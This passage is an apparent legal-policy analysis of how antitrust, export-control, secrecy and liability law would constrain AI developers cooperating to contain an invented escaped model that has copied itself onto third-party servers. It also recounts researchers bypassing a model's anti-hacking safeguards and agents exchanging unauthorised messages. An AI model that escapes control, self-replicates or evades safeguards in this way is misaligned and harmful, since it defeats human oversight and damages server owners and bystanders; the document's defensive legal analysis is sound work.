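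The Supreme Court rejected Pacific's argument that any group boycott is illegal per se. Justice William Brennan explained that in the boycott cases where the Court had applied the per se rule, the boycotters were generally trying to put competitors at a disadvantage by cutting them off from suppliers or customers. They often controlled something the victim needed in order to compete, often dominated the market, and usually had no plausible claim that the boycott made the market work better. Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something essential, so the rule of reason applied.

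Some of these points would count against D and E. F cannot train or sell a model without computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and a new customer may wait months for scarce chips elsewhere. All three also build AI models or invest in companies that do. If D sells a chatbot that competes with F's, F will argue that its rivals have cut off its access to an essential input.

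D and E have a stronger justification, because they can say that F's copies are attacking their other customers, and they would not be punishing F for its prices. A year after *Northwest*, in the Indiana dentists' case, the Supreme Court described the per se rule as generally limited to powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. An emergency suspension of a dangerous customer does not fit that description closely. A court would probably use the rule of reason if D and E had no AI products of their own, but the result would be hard to predict if they did.

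Closing the accounts that launch copies is easy to defend. Refusing to host F's payroll software or its unrelated older models, or keeping F out after the danger has passed, is much harder to defend because it hurts F without containing anything. D and E should write down the technical condition for resuming service and apply it even if F's return hurts their own sales.

They should also give F a chance to answer, even if only by telephone. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had told its members to disconnect their private wires to two Texas securities dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Exchange had a statutory duty to regulate its members, but it could not show that this duty justified cutting the dealers off without a hearing. Brennan later made clear that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make a boycott illegal.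 D and E should still call, because F's explanation might show that they have the wrong company.

D can avoid most of this by refusing alone, as its terms of service very probably allow when an account attacks others. E may then do the same. In 1954 the Court considered a suburban Baltimore cinema that could not get new films because every major distributor had refused it. It held that the distributors' knowledge of each other's refusals did not prove an agreement.

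In practice, D and E need to talk, or F will move its copies from one to the other. A can send the same technical warning to both. D can tell E which servers the copies used and that it has closed them. It should not ask whether E will follow, and E should not say so before deciding. Each should keep a dated note of its own reasons. These precautions matter even though everybody knows what the others are likely to do, because American courts distinguish between predicting a rival's decision and obtaining its commitment.

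### What a government order would change

If an official with the legal power to do so ordered D and E to cut F off, D and E would not need an agreement with each other. Felstead considers a statutory duty to pause development the cleanest solution for the same reason, though in June 2026 he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

Government encouragement alone does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials who "winked at" a scheme could not give it immunity, because only Congress could do that. The September letter from state lawmakers therefore gives no protection, and neither would a call from the White House asking D and E to do the right thing.

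An order also covers only the conduct it requires. If the government told D and E to suspend F for 72 hours and they agreed between themselves to keep it out for a month, they would have to defend the other 27 days without relying on the order. Before an emergency, providers could ask which official has the authority to sign such an order, and on what legal basis. During one, they can give that official the technical evidence and leave the decision to the government.

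## Would export controls and secrecy rules block shared models, compute or intelligence?

A government order can also hinder joint defence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and for two weeks the company could not lawfully let its own foreign engineers use them. As of 5 December 2026 no such order is publicly known to be in force, and American rules require no licence for most of what A, B and C would share. But the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company within hours, and in June it took weeks to lift one. Secrecy law is stricter about what officials may tell developers, though it has a usable emergency exception.

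### What export law covers

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also have military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to everything in the United States and to everything of American origin wherever it is. A copy of A's model on a server in Frankfurt is therefore under American jurisdiction.

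Not every transfer needs a licence. Companies can send items that are not on BIS's control list, known as EAR99 items, to most places without one. They still need a licence to send them to embargoed countries such as North Korea, to foreign companies on a blacklist called the Entity List, or for some uses, including foreign military intelligence. Published software and information fall outside the regulations, so a developer that releases an open-weight model needs no licence.

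If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing leaves the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. It also does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains, but it usually covers an engineer on a temporary work visa.

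A similar rule applies abroad. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a laboratory in London that shows controlled American technology to a French engineer has re-exported it to France, unless an exception applies.

Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties do not require intent and can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all, which would deter a developer with customers in 100 countries more than the fine would.

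The government can control something new without changing its list. It can send one company an is-informed letter stating that a particular item or transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce does not publish the letters and need not invite public comment before sending them.

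### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing powerful models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group from Anthropic's partner programme for defensive security work.

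Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites a different account from a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

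On 12 June, a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

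Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what the legal basis was, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington.

Meanwhile Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the flaw. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. This supports its view that the danger was modest, although Anthropic stood to benefit from that result.

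On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Export controls still applied to Fable, and to Mythos for everyone else. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

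Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, 2026).

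The order also hindered defenders. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected because it was hampering legitimate security work. For two weeks it shut out some of the people best placed to repair the model. Rozenshtein (2026) had warned on 15 June, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that controls on a model could bar the researchers the government needed to fix it. An emergency team fighting a rogue system would face the same problem if one of its models came under such an order.

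### Was access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

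Neither fits the letter easily. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas the letter covered both a Canadian lawyer and a Russian officer. The 2018 Act sets out a process for emerging technologies that includes consultation between departments and public notice, and the House members asked whether Commerce had followed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need their formal sign-off, S&P Global (2026) reported.

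The larger doubt is whether letting someone query a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never gets the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or controlled technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

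Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that foreign rivals can distil a model by questioning it, so access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay finds this weak because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code with great effort. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks a model's answers might themselves count as technology if they contain the information needed to build, for instance, tools for a cyberattack.

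No published decision has settled the point, and the customer's lawsuit lost much of its purpose once Fable returned. Anthropic had good arguments on 12 June but still complied within hours, because a company that misjudges export law risks prosecution. A and its rivals would do the same. The weakness of the legal theory therefore matters less for joint defence than the fact that officials have used it once.

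### Weights, chips and rented computers

American export controls briefly listed model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, controlled exports of the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

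Nothing has replaced that entry. Weights are still the part of a model that fits export law best, because someone can copy and keep them, as both Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accept. But without a listing, A can ordinarily send its weights to B's foreign engineers, or to most countries, without a licence. All that remains is the voluntary testing process in the June executive order, backed by the possibility of another letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know whether the control applied to it.

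Chips are under much tighter control. Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced ones to China and to other countries under an American arms embargo. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS fears that buyers will pass chips on. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in those five countries if they report it.

The same rule covers remote computing, which matters more in an emergency because chips take too long to ship and install. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows this position but does not abandon it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre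 if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A data centre abroad also needs a licence if it later starts to serve such a customer.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If C's 10,000 idle chips were H100s in Norway, lending them all to a Chinese borrower would be 13 times the limit, while lending them to A or B would need no licence. The rule concerns data centres outside the United States, so on its face it would not stop C from giving a Chinese team time on machines in Texas.

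### The invented case under these rules

Suppose A's emergency team has 60 engineers, 25 of them foreign nationals on temporary visas. Today all 60 can work on A's escaped model, and B can let them query its tracing model. If Commerce sent B a letter on Saturday morning like the one it sent in June, the 25 foreign nationals would have to stop using the tracing model at once. B might also have to disconnect the other 35 if it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

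B can prepare for that by recording which members of a joint team are foreign persons under export law. It should not keep foreigners off the team as a precaution, because American law restricts discrimination by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against permanent residents.

How B lends its tracing model matters more than the size of the team. If B runs the model on its own servers, outsiders receive only its answers, which BIS has traditionally not treated as an export. If B hands over the weights, it has released technology, and any later control would apply to every copy and every foreign engineer who opens one. A's laboratory in London would then need a licence to receive the weights and perhaps another to show them to staff from third countries. Hosting the model also protects B's trade secrets,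 so there are few reasons to hand over the weights unless the team must run the model on a network cut off from the internet.

Warnings and detection tools cross borders more easily. The export list controls technology for developing "intrusion software", software designed to evade a computer's defences, but since 2022 the entry has excluded what BIS calls cyber incident response. This means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for repairing the damage. A can rely on this exclusion without applying for anything, and it covers exchanges with German and British hosting firms as well as American ones. However, the main licence exception for tools that break into servers does not apply if the exporter knows that someone will use them on a system without the owner's permission.

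An export normally means that somebody sent or released an item, and A did neither when its model copied itself to Germany and China. It is therefore unclear whether A exported the copies, though this hardly matters while weights are unlisted. If they were controlled, BIS might ask whether A's poor security had allowed the escape. A would be wise to report it at once, since BIS reduces penalties for companies that come forward.

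A Chinese developer, G, might also find copies on its own cloud. A can tell G how to recognise them, since the exclusion for incident response has no exception for China. A could also publish the warning without a licence, though the escaped copies might read it. Sharing weights is harder. If G is an ordinary company that is not on the Entity List, A could send it weights unless A knew they were meant for military intelligence, and A would have little time to find out. If G is on the list, A needs a licence to send it any unpublished American technology, however harmless. The US government added Zhipu to the list in January 2025. Hugging Face used one of Zhipu's GLM models to investigate the July attack.

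BIS reminds exporters that complying with its regulations does not relieve them of duties under foreign laws. China's Data Security Law, for instance, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval. G could perhaps send its server logs to A, but it would risk breaking that law if it knew that A would pass them to the FBI.

### Classified intelligence and secret inventions

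The US government may know things about a rogue system that the developers do not. Its intelligence agencies might have seen copies communicating on foreign networks, and would probably classify that information to protect how they obtained it. Under a 2009 executive order, a person may see classified information only if an official has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. Foreign citizens can get access only in rare cases, so the 25 visa-holders on A's team would have to leave the room when it was discussed.

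A clearance takes months, and a company also needs approval of its premises before it can store classified documents. Large cloud providers with defence contracts already have both. A developer that has never worked for the government may have neither, so D might learn where A's rogue model is running and be unable to tell A.

For this reason the order has an emergency clause. When necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, the head of an agency, or someone that official designates, may authorise disclosure to people who are not otherwise eligible. The agency must disclose as little as possible and tell the recipients how to protect the information. It reports the disclosure afterwards, so no committee has to meet first. But the agency decides whether to disclose. A cannot demand the information, and an official who is unsure whether a model that drains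 bank accounts is a threat to life may prefer to wait for legal advice.

Agencies often avoid the problem by removing the sensitive parts. A server's address is useful to D even if nobody explains how the government found it. The 2015 Act on cyber threat information requires federal agencies to have procedures for quickly sharing such indicators, in classified form with cleared company staff and in unclassified form more widely.

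Secrecy rules can also cover information that the developers produce themselves. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. If A's model had worked out part of a weapon design, A's transcripts could contain secrets that no one at A was cleared to read, and sending them to B would be a further disclosure. The emergency clause in the 2009 order would probably not help, because the order does not override the Atomic Energy Act.

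Invention secrecy orders are a much smaller obstacle. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application if a defence agency considers publication harmful to national security. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. An order lasts up to a year, the office can renew it, and an inventor who breaks it faces up to two years in prison. Because the orders follow from patent applications, B is very unlikely to receive one for a detector that its engineers wrote on Saturday. But if B applied last year for a patent on a method of tracing escaped models and received an order, it could not explain the method to A or C without a permit.

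### Foreign investors and the Pentagon's blacklist

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of federal departments, reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. Since 2020 it has also reviewed some smaller stakes that give a foreign investor access to sensitive technology or a seat on the board. C's three-week loan of chips to a British or Japanese rival gives nobody shares or control, so the committee would ordinarily have nothing to review. It could, however, review a joint company with a foreign shareholder. Some foreign-owned businesses have security agreements with the committee that limit which staff may see American data, and would have to check those agreements before joining the team.

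Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is wider in one respect, because ministers can review transfers of assets, including ideas and techniques, as well as shares. An exclusive licence to B's tracing model could fall within the Act, but ministers are very unlikely to be interested in ordinary access for a few weeks.

The Defense Department has also tried to influence who works with Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Just Security dates the label to February, while Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) dates it to March. Rozenshtein called the move legally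 dubious, and in June Anthropic was still fighting it in court.

Labels of this kind let the government exclude a supplier from military contracts and from contractors' work on them. They do not make it unlawful for two private companies to fight a rogue system together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed a broader effect when he announced the step, saying that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In the invented case, D and E both have large defence contracts, and their lawyers would notice such a statement even if they thought it had no legal force.

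So far, the largest companies appear to have kept working with Anthropic. At the end of June, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell to the Pentagon, were drafting a common scale with Anthropic for rating the severity of flaws in a model's safeguards. A smaller contractor with one big military customer might still stay away. The Commerce Department did more than the Defense Department that month to determine who could work with Anthropic, because Commerce's letter of 26 June contained an actual list.

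### How long permission takes

| Rule | Ordinary time | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Decision, or referral to the President, within 90 days | BIS may hurry an application, with no deadline |
| Is-informed letter | Takes effect on receipt; Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days | Commerce can exempt named organisations, which took 14 days in June |
| Classified information | Months for a clearance | An agency head can approve disclosure at once |
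| Invention secrecy order | Up to a year, renewable | Permit from the Patent Office, with no deadline |
| Foreign-investment review | 45 days, plus 45 for an investigation | No general waiver, but short loans normally fall outside it |

The 90-day limit comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*. An applicant can also telephone to ask for emergency processing. BIS grants it when the circumstances justify it "in its sole judgement", and then only tries to hurry the other departments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013 edition). BIS has previously given priority to licences that exporters urgently needed to protect national security or life and property, during a lapse in federal funding, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But even two days would be too long against a system as fast as the agents in the July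 incident.

Developers cannot collect licences in advance to share model weights, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not currently control weights and does not license what it does not control. An application to share them with a London laboratory would normally be returned unprocessed. A developer can ask for an advisory opinion instead, but BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* warns that an opinion does not oblige the agency to grant a licence later.

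In the second June letter, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, after two weeks of negotiations. Frontier developers could more practically ask Commerce to agree to the same exemption in advance, so that any future letter about a dangerous model would not apply to the engineers working to contain it, including foreign nationals. They could also ask the intelligence agencies to name the official who can approve an emergency disclosure outside office hours.

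## What liability would firms run by acting against a rogue system?

A developer that deletes a rogue copy from someone else's server may commit a federal crime, even if the copy is of its own model. The server owner's consent, a court order or a warrant would make the deletion lawful, but the developer might still have to pay for anything it broke. American law protects companies from such claims in a few other emergencies, but none of those protections clearly covers AI developers acting together. Antitrust exemptions do not help, because they apply only to claims about competition.

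### Entering a stranger's server

The main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to send a computer a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of data, a program or a system, so deleting a file very probably counts. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including machines abroad whose use affects American commerce. It also punishes conspiracy, so B's engineers could be guilty if they helped A plan the deletion, even if they never touched the server.

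An engineer at A who logs into a small hosting firm's server and deletes a copy of the rogue system could face up to ten years in prison if the firm's losses, including the cost of investigating, reach $5,000 within a year. Two technicians who each spend 20 hours at $150 an hour checking what happened would cost $6,000. Copying the weights back to A first could be a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years because the information is worth more than $5,000.

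A probably committed no crime under the Act when its model broke into the same server, because the offences require a person to act knowingly or intentionally and A never wanted the model to escape. A therefore runs a greater risk of prosecution for removing the copy than for letting it out. The Act also bars civil suits brought under it over negligently designed software.

The Act has no exception for self-defence. It exempts only the lawfully authorised work of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. A could plead necessity, the general defence that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. In 2001, however, the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise that defence when a statute does not provide for it. Courts that allow it require that the defendant had no lawful alternative, and telephoning the hosting firm would usually count as a lawful alternative.

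Federal prosecutors might well not charge A's engineer. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told them not to charge good-faith security research, which includes correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. But deleting files on somebody else's server is quite different from research, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors or the hosting firm, which has two years to sue. It also has no effect abroad, where Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the German criminal code forbid unauthorised interference with computers.

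The consent of a machine's owner removes most of the liability. D can delete copies from its own servers, and a small hosting firm can let A do the same on its machines. The 2015 Act on cyber threat information expressly permits this if the owner agrees in writing and the measure protects that owner's rights or property. Deleting a copy that steals computing time from the hosting firm easily meets the second condition. The argument is weaker if the copy pays its hosting bills and attacks only other companies.

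The 2015 Act bars lawsuits over monitoring and information sharing, but not over damage caused by a defensive measure. If the Act expires on 11 December, written consent will still help A, because access with the owner's permission is not unauthorised.

A should get permission from the hosting firm as well as from the customer whose account the model stole. The customer may be glad to let A in, but an appeal court held in 2016 that a company broke the 1986 Act by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given it permission.

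Developers may have more freedom to trace escaped copies of a model than to delete them. A developer could build a beacon into the software that runs its models, so that an escaped copy reports its location. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, John Carlin, a lawyer at Paul Weiss, says that beacons are in a "grayer area", but that using one to cause damage looks more like traditional hacking back (breaking into an attacker's computer in response).

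### Attempts to permit hacking back

In 2017 Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. It would have given victims of an intrusion a defence to prosecution for leaving their own network to identify or disrupt the attacker, provided they notified the FBI first. Neither that bill nor the 2019 version reached a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief.

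The bill would have given A little help even if it had passed. It would not have protected anyone who destroyed information belonging to others, though A could have argued that it owned the weights. It allowed little beyond reconnaissance on an innocent third party's machine, such as the hosting firm's server. The hosting firm could still have sued A.

More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. heise online's *Cyber pirates* describes a 2025 proposal to let private operators attack foreign fraud gangs and other hostile groups online. In July 2026 Representative Tim Burchett and Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader bill that would let the President commission private contractors against foreign cyberattacks, according to the Office of Congressman Tim Burchett's *Congressman Burchett Introduces Bill to Allow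 to President to Issue Cyber Letters* (2026). Congress has passed none of these bills, and all of them are written for foreign enemies, whereas A's model is an American product that escaped by itself.

President Trump created a more limited programme on 12 August 2026. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), companies that pass vetting can contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and then propose operations against foreign criminal groups. Officials from both departments must coordinate, and the company needs written approval before each operation. The government can require the company to post a bond of at least $1 million. A company that finds it is unexpectedly hitting an American system or person must stop and report the incident immediately.

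Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) contrasts the programme with the historical ban on private counterattacks. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) interprets it more cautiously, as a framework for government contractors that does not appear to authorise independent hacking back. The memorandum supports WilmerHale's reading, since it states that the government will control every operation and that the 1986 Act still applies.

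The programme could help if a foreign gang stole A's weights and ran them. It does not cover a model that nobody directs, because the target must be a foreign group. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026), Leonard Bailey also doubts that firms able to act at scale will join, because he expects their executives to avoid operations with ill-defined legal and operational risks.

### Court orders and warrants

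Courts have allowed companies and the FBI to disrupt botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled by one operator. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unknown people in a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet that it thought could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. The judge heard Microsoft's request in secret so that the operators had no time to move, and on the day it filed she ordered that 277 internet domains used by Waledac be disconnected. Within about three days Microsoft reported that it had cut off most of the infected machines. But its investigation had taken months, and the malicious software stayed on the victims' computers.

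A civil suit needs a defendant, and software cannot be sued. Microsoft could assume that a person controlled each domain, but A's escaped model has no operator except A. A could ask a judge to order the hosting firms to remove the copies, arguing that the firms hold A's trade secrets without permission. That claim is untested, and many firms would probably remove the copies without a lawsuit, but it might be worth filing against a firm that does not respond to A's requests.

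The FBI has gone further and deleted malicious code from private machines without first asking their owners. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. Many owners cleaned up their servers, but hundreds of American machines still had web shells weeks later. On 9 April a judge in Houston gave the FBI 14 days to access the servers through the web shells, copy the shells and delete them. The Justice Department announced the operation four days later, and the FBI then tried to notify the owners.

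The warrant came 38 days after Microsoft's disclosure, mostly because the government first waited for owners to act. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone in a few hours. Since 2016, one judge has also been able to authorise remote searches of damaged computers across the country if they are in at least five of the 94 federal court districts. A's engineers can prepare the technical evidence and, if asked, help the agents carry out the warrant.

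The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law traces this kind of cooperation between private organisations and the government back to the operation against a botnet called Coreflood. In April 2011 a court let the government replace Coreflood's control servers with one run by a non-profit, which sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the malicious software. The same method would work on A's copies only if they took instructions from a server that a court could reach.

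An American warrant does not give the FBI authority over machines in Germany, Britain or China. The FBI would need those countries' police to act, or the owners to consent. The targets of American hackers can also sue abroad, and WilmerHale points out that the UK Supreme Court recently denied immunity to a foreign state over the hacking of people in Britain. A private developer would have an even weaker claim to immunity.

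### Paying for what the defence breaks

Suppose a hosting firm gives A written permission and A's team deletes the wrong files, so that a hospital loses its appointment system for three days. The hospital, which did not consent, would sue for negligence and would have to show that the team owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss.

Courts are more lenient towards people who make mistakes in a sudden emergency, but generally not towards those whose own negligence caused it. B could use this rule if its engineers chose badly on Saturday night, whereas A probably could not. American courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses if they have no contract with the defendant. This rule might defeat a claim for lost fees, but not a claim by a patient injured because doctors could not see her records.

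Necessity can sometimes justify deliberate damage, though this defence is more clearly established in the law of civil wrongs than in federal criminal law. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. Its owner sued for the goods he could have saved, and lost. In 1910, a Minnesota court ordered a shipowner to pay $500 for damage to a dock where he had kept his ship tied during a storm. He had acted reasonably, but had protected his own property at someone else's expense. A would compare the rogue system to the fire, but a hosting firm would argue that A, like the shipowner, was saving itself.

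American law gives B a further reason to hesitate. It generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who volunteers must take reasonable care. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, applies this principle to someone who undertakes to provide services for another that are necessary to protect a third person. The volunteer is liable for physical harm caused by its carelessness if it increased the risk, if it took over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or if somebody relied on its help.

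If B agrees to watch a hospital's servers for rogue copies, and the hospital's usual security contractor stands down as a result, B could be liable to a patient hurt by a copy that it carelessly missed. If B had never agreed to keep watch, the patient would have had no claim against it. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 1955 to a lighthouse whose lamp had gone out. The government had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it did, it had to keep the light working or warn ships that it was out.

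An industry body can also owe a duty of care. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its members and had opposed a blood screening test early in the AIDS epidemic. A man had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, and the jury put 30% of the fault on the association. If the Frontier Model Forum told hosting firms that a particular check would find every copy of A's model, it could face a similar claim.

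Pooling makes it harder to limit what each company owes. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible for the same harm. Suppose a jury awards the hospital $50 million and puts 70% of the fault on A, 20% on B and 10% on C. If each company owed only its share, C would pay $5 million. Under the traditional rule, the hospital could collect all $50 million from C, which would have to recover the other $45 million from A and B, and A might be bankrupt by then. Many states have limited the rule. California, for instance, applies it to financial losses but not to pain and suffering.

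C would not be at fault merely for lending chips, but a court might treat the pool as a joint enterprise, in which each member is liable for the others' negligence. Courts usually look for a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal say in how the members pursue that purpose. The pool's agreement could put one company in charge of all deletions and have A promise to reimburse the others for claims. C should check whether A would have enough money left to honour that promise.

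When one firm uses another's model, both could be liable for damage it does. Suppose B's tracing model, used by A's team, mistakes an innocent customer's database for a rogue copy and erases it. A would be the obvious defendant because its team was using the model and should have checked before letting it delete anything. B could also be liable if it knew the model made such mistakes and failed to warn A. The model itself cannot be liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for the wrong information it gave.

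The customer might also sue B under product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim over a chatbot go ahead. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even if the supplier charges nothing, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can use it to claim compensation for injury and for the loss of personal data, but a hosting firm could not use it to recover its business losses.

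### Incident records as evidence

A company that warns its rivals also creates evidence against itself. If A tells B on Saturday that its model escaped through a flaw its engineers first noticed in May, the hospital's lawyers can demand the message and use it to argue that A could have prevented the escape. They would look for statements like OpenAI's admission that staff saw unauthorised messages between agents weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

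The warning also affects B, which can hardly plead ignorance if its own model later escapes through the same flaw. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that B not receive the details, which would be the worst result for everyone else.

Companies often try to keep incident reports confidential by having their lawyers commission them, but this can fail. After hackers stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank hired the security firm Mandiant through its outside lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

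Sending legal advice to a competitor ordinarily ends the advice's confidentiality, unless the two companies have a common legal interest. The 2015 Act preserves legal privilege when a company gives threat indicators to the federal government, but has no matching rule for a warning to a rival. The Act bars lawsuits over shared indicators, but does not stop plaintiffs from using an indicator to prove that A was careless about the escape.

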